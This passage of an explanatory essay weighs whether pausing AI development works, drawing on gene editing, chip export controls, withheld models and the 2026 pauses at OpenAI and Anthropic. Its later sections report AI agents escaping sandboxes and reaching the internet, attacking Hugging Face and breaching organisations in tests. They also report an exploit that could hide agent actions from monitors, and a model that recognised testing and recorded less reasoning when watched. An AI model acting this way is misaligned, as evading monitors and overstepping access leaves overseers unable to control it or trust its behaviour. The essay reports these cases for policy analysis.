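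The pause is a rare example of the deliberate, temporary halt that advocates of pacing want. It lasted three years, and officials used the time to commission a risk assessment and design a review process. However, it affected only a few academics, who made no money from their experiments and whose rivals gained no military or commercial advantage by continuing. They mostly complied, but that is weak evidence about how companies would act if a three-month delay could lose them their customers.

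### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child can pass the change on. It became practical after scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA, in 2012. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go further until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use.

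Many countries already prohibited implanting edited human embryos. China's official guidelines also prohibited it, but breaking them carried no criminal penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including in China, condemned him. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the birth of a third child from an edited embryo became public. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

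No one has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He's experiment, though more should have followed if others had been waiting for somebody to go first. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and none explicitly permitted it.

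This is remarkable because many fertility clinics could obtain the equipment and the staff. Grace cites the genetic modification of people as an economically valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. On this evidence, displacement after 2018 was close to zero.

But the incentive to edit embryos was weaker than it seems. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually test several embryos and choose one without it. A country that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait 20 years for the benefit, and nobody knows which edits would produce them. A better AI model, by contrast, can earn money within weeks of release. Interest in embryo editing is also returning. In 2025, American start-ups raised money to research it, including one that raised about $30 million.

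The count of gene-edited births may also be too low. He Jiankui worked in secret and was discovered only shortly before he planned to announce the births. A clinic that wanted to avoid prison would keep quiet, and an edited child looks like any other. The restraint failed once, harming three children at most. If one careless developer of a technology could harm millions of people, one violation in several years would be a serious failure.

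### Lists of technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, has collected examples of technologies that people did not pursue despite incentives to do so. Grace's own list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and new recreational drugs. She also cites vaccines against strep A bacteria. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

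She also argues that weak obstacles can hold a technology back even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans. If a drug needed that much could be neglected for 11 years, she thinks, economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people usually assume.

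Some of her entries are weaker evidence than others. Several European countries banned fracking, but it made the United States the world's largest oil producer, and countries still build nuclear power stations. These two entries show restraint by some countries rather than by the whole world. Grace doubts whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong on the list, because they may not be very useful.

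natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, adds cases in which rival governments agreed to hold back, and gives reasons to discount most of them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere moved the tests underground. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was easy to check. The 1975 convention against biological weapons covered weapons that had no commercial value and that militaries could replace with better ones, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it anyway. Many of these agreements date from about 1963 to 1975, when relations between the superpowers may have been unusually favourable.

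The more basic problem is that both lists were compiled by looking for successes. Suppose a list contains ten technologies that people successfully restrained. The success rate would be 83% if people had tried to restrain 12 technologies, but 10% if they had tried to restrain 100. The list would look the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to estimate how likely a new attempt is to work.

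Attempts at restraint have also failed, as with the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of American scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build it. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, largely for fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. The Soviet Union was already working on one, and tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. In this case, the argument that others would build it anyway seems to have been right.

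Selection can also work the other way. Historians find little record of a technology that people abandoned before anyone knew what it could do, so the most complete successes of restraint may be missing from the lists.

Even a hand-picked list of restricted technologies can refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable and possible, because one real counterexample is enough. But the list can't show that people would hold back AI, because that depends on whether AI resembles the technologies on it, and two differences stand out.

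AI makes far more money than most of the restricted technologies did. American states provided about $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, a large sum for the field. At the end of 2025 the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30 billion, roughly 120 times as much. Revenue isn't the same as research funding, but a company with billions in sales has far more to lose from a restriction than a university laboratory, and far more money to fight it. Grace replies that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, however much a safe one would earn. This is a good reply if the makers believe in the danger, but if they think the risk is small or will fall mostly on other people, they still have a financial reason to build it.

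AI is also harder to monitor, as natezsharpe points out. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Training the largest models needs data centres that are visible from space, so a government could probably find them, but it would still have to learn what the computers inside were doing. Someone could also carry a better training method out of the building on a memory stick.

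The successful restrictions on the lists often relied on something a few people could control. A company can't sell a vaccine without a regulator's approval, so one strict regulator in a large market can discourage companies everywhere. Nuclear weapons depend on plants that produce uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries.

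## What happened when AI development was restricted or held back

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. AI companies have also kept some of their models from the public and, in 2026, paused parts of their training. These cases are more directly relevant than the stem cell and bird flu cases, but they are harder to interpret as experiments. Most of the restrictions lasted only weeks and involved one or two companies, and there is no similar, unrestricted field to compare them with, as there was for stem cell research with RNA interference.

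### Chips for Chinese developers

Export controls show how far a government can extend its country's lead in AI, which a pause would then use up. They don't show what happens when the leader holds back, because they restrict the follower.

The US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed repeatedly. Nvidia responded to the first version with the H800, a chip just within the limits, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model behind its success in early 2025. The US government stopped sales of the H800 in late 2023, and in December 2024 it stopped sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2026 it loosened the rules and approved sales of the much stronger H200. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

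The controls have worked best on manufacturing. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough fast memory. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

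US export controls have worked less well at limiting China's use of American chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

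Renting is the largest channel, and the rules still allowed it. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the trained model.

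Enforcement can close a particular supply route. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Chinese companies could still rent servers that stayed in those countries, so their total computing power probably fell by much less.

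#### What the controls did to the lead

China's lag behind American AI models has not clearly grown under chip export controls. Chinese models were about six months behind in late 2026, and Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months. But the effect of the controls should be measured against how far behind China would be if it could buy chips freely. IFP estimates that compute alone would put Chinese developers 13 months behind, before distillation recovers about half of that. This suggests that copying has hidden part of the controls' effect.

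Nobody knows how much of the compute gap comes from the controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even without the controls. If American companies would have had four times as much compute as Chinese ones without the controls, instead of 16 times, the controls account for 6.5 of the 13 months under the rule derived from IFP's figures. If they would have had eight times as much, the controls account for 3.25 months.

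The export controls on chips also help American companies go faster. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so American customers buy most of the chips that China can't. This lengthens the American lead without slowing the most advanced AI development, and the extra months make AI safer only if American companies later use them to slow down.

Some people who stress the race with China have also wanted to sell it more chips. David Sacks, who said that every month counted, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was President Trump's AI adviser. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. 80,000 Hours notes that this also suited his business. Such dependence may be an advantage, but someone willing to give up months of lead for it can't also treat every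 lost month as a reason not to slow down.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the US would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips. If Chinese AI falls further behind American AI in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to reduced access to chips, because American companies also made it harder to distill their models in the same months.

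### Models that developers kept back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

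OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and others matched it before the release. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing by following the method in OpenAI's paper. In October, Google published T5, a language model about seven times as large. Gokaslan and Cohen were the first to publish a comparable model, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so the restriction kept such a model from the public for about six months.

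Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the result, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He argued that developers should get used to caution before somebody built a really dangerous model. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. His decision made little practical difference, because Gokaslan and Cohen published their own copy two months later.

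The harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 mostly didn't happen. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 is therefore a poor test of whether delay prevents harm, though it does show how quickly others could copy a cheap model with a published training method.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model had found thousands of software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. By May, AISI had tested both models, and both were far above the earlier trend in hacking ability.

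OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so the short gap shows how close the two companies already were. It doesn't show how OpenAI reacted or prove that the restriction was pointless. Anthropic also limited only who could use the model and kept building better ones, so the case can't show what happens when a leading company stops development.

Open-weight developers matter more for criminals, who want a model without safeguards. The Chinese open-weight models AISI assessed in July matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, all older than Mythos Preview. In November, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match Mythos Preview. Defenders have therefore had at least seven months' warning, though probably mostly because Chinese models usually lag. Anthropic's restriction may have added some time, because rivals can't easily distil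 a model they can't use.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the case people argue about, in which a leading company slows its own AI development. The table gives the date each company made its pause public.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods | Not stated |
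| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | A few weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

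In August, right after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each type of work and let it resume under stricter security. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune (2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra*.

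OpenAI said the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's work, monitoring would use a sixth of its computing power. Under the rule derived from IFP's figures, losing that much would shorten the company's lead by a little under one month. The actual loss should be smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything in this way.

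#### What the delays achieved

OpenAI's 11-day pause in frontier model training in September is the best evidence that even a short delay can be useful. The company stopped training after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

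OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that, in a review earlier in 2026, they had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

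In July, OpenAI suspended access to a model that some staff had been using. The model could work alone for long periods, and it had behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. The company made new tests from what it had seen, improved the safeguards and then restored access. Researchers could only have learned about this behaviour by running the model, which supports Amodei's view that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023.

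Extra time didn't solve the problems with testing. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

#### What rivals did meanwhile

It is unclear whether rivals exploited or copied the pauses. Anthropic paused some work in the same summer as OpenAI, but it had its own reason, because its models had breached three organisations during tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and OpenAI began releasing Astra within days. Outsiders don't know when either model would have come out without the pauses.

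The pauses were also too short for anyone to measure their effect on the race. If time horizons double every four months, a rival improves its horizon by about 6% over an 11-day pause and about 27% over six weeks. METR's estimate for a single strong model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so even a complete transfer of progress from one company to another would be too small to detect.

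Pauses may set companies back further if AI takes over more of the work. 80,000 Hours argues that a company pausing for a month today loses about a month to its competitors, but would lose several months to a rival whose AI systems could do all the research, because that rival would move faster than the leader does now. OpenAI already says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If the argument is right, the small setbacks from the pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to how much time a company would lose by pausing later.

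Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The comparison holds in the earlier table of two states only if a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. If it is much worse, a trustworthy promise to pause would be enough. Altman and several OpenAI researchers spoke that summer as if it would be much worse. One of the researchers, Leo Gao, said people had to coordinate to slow down to survive.

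#### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's delay in November is the most informative case because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). According to Rojas, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. Customers could still use all its existing models.

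The AI Futures Project estimated that an AI company might lead its nearest American rival by no more than two months, so a six-week delay could use up much of that lead. OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the day he published his essay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It wasn't clear in the first days whether any rival would also postpone a training run.

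Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes legislation with speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the record of restricting or holding back AI development is mixed. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still oppose it, fear of China can't be his decisive reason for opposing a pause. Mowshowitz also thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely.

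### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The argument that others would build it anyway also appears in the companies' written rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

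80,000 Hours describes OpenAI's clause as permission to cut corners when somebody else does, but leaves out the conditions attached to it. 80,000 Hours' more general objection is harder to answer. Each company applies its own rules and can change them when it likes, so nobody outside OpenAI decides whether the conditions have been met.

OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use an equally capable rival model that lacks safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But a rival's failure to control its AI doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to lose control of its own, so relaxing containment for this reason would add a second danger.

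Rivals may also meet the condition quite often. OpenAI first launched a model at its High level for hacking in February 2026. The Chinese open-weight models AISI assessed in July were roughly as capable as closed models from around that time. If publishing a model whose safeguards anyone can remove counts as releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the clause could apply within half a year of each new danger level. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but the announcement didn't mention the clause.

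Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The new version dropped that unconditional promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic wrote in the policy that pausing while less careful developers continued "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

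Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. That is a reason for more caution, but it isn't a reply to Anthropic's point about rivals, which are so close that one company pausing alone delays the frontier very little. The old promise to pause whatever others did could still have given rivals less reason to fear being overtaken.

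In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements to limit nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against his view, although a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

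In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent further incidents.

A rival did copy one recent commitment. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise soon afterwards. Both companies have started letting evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says neither gives them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's promise supports Amodei's claim that a leader can influence its rivals, but it isn't evidence that a rival would copy a delay.

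### Talks between the United States and China

The pauses involved American companies, but the argument that others would build advanced AI anyway is strongest when applied to China. In late September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements, the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

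On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, partly to prevent misunderstandings. He added that they would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

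Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to the Chinese account, as reported by Rediff, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

These limits cover how armies use AI, and neither government has announced a limit on how fast companies develop it. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI but has mostly emphasised open-source models and access for developing countries, which would spread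 AI capabilities faster.

The talks therefore don't show whether China would slow down if the United States did, because neither side has publicly offered to. They may still make such an offer easier to check, because a government that knows how its rival tests models and hears quickly when something goes wrong has more evidence than benchmark scores. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
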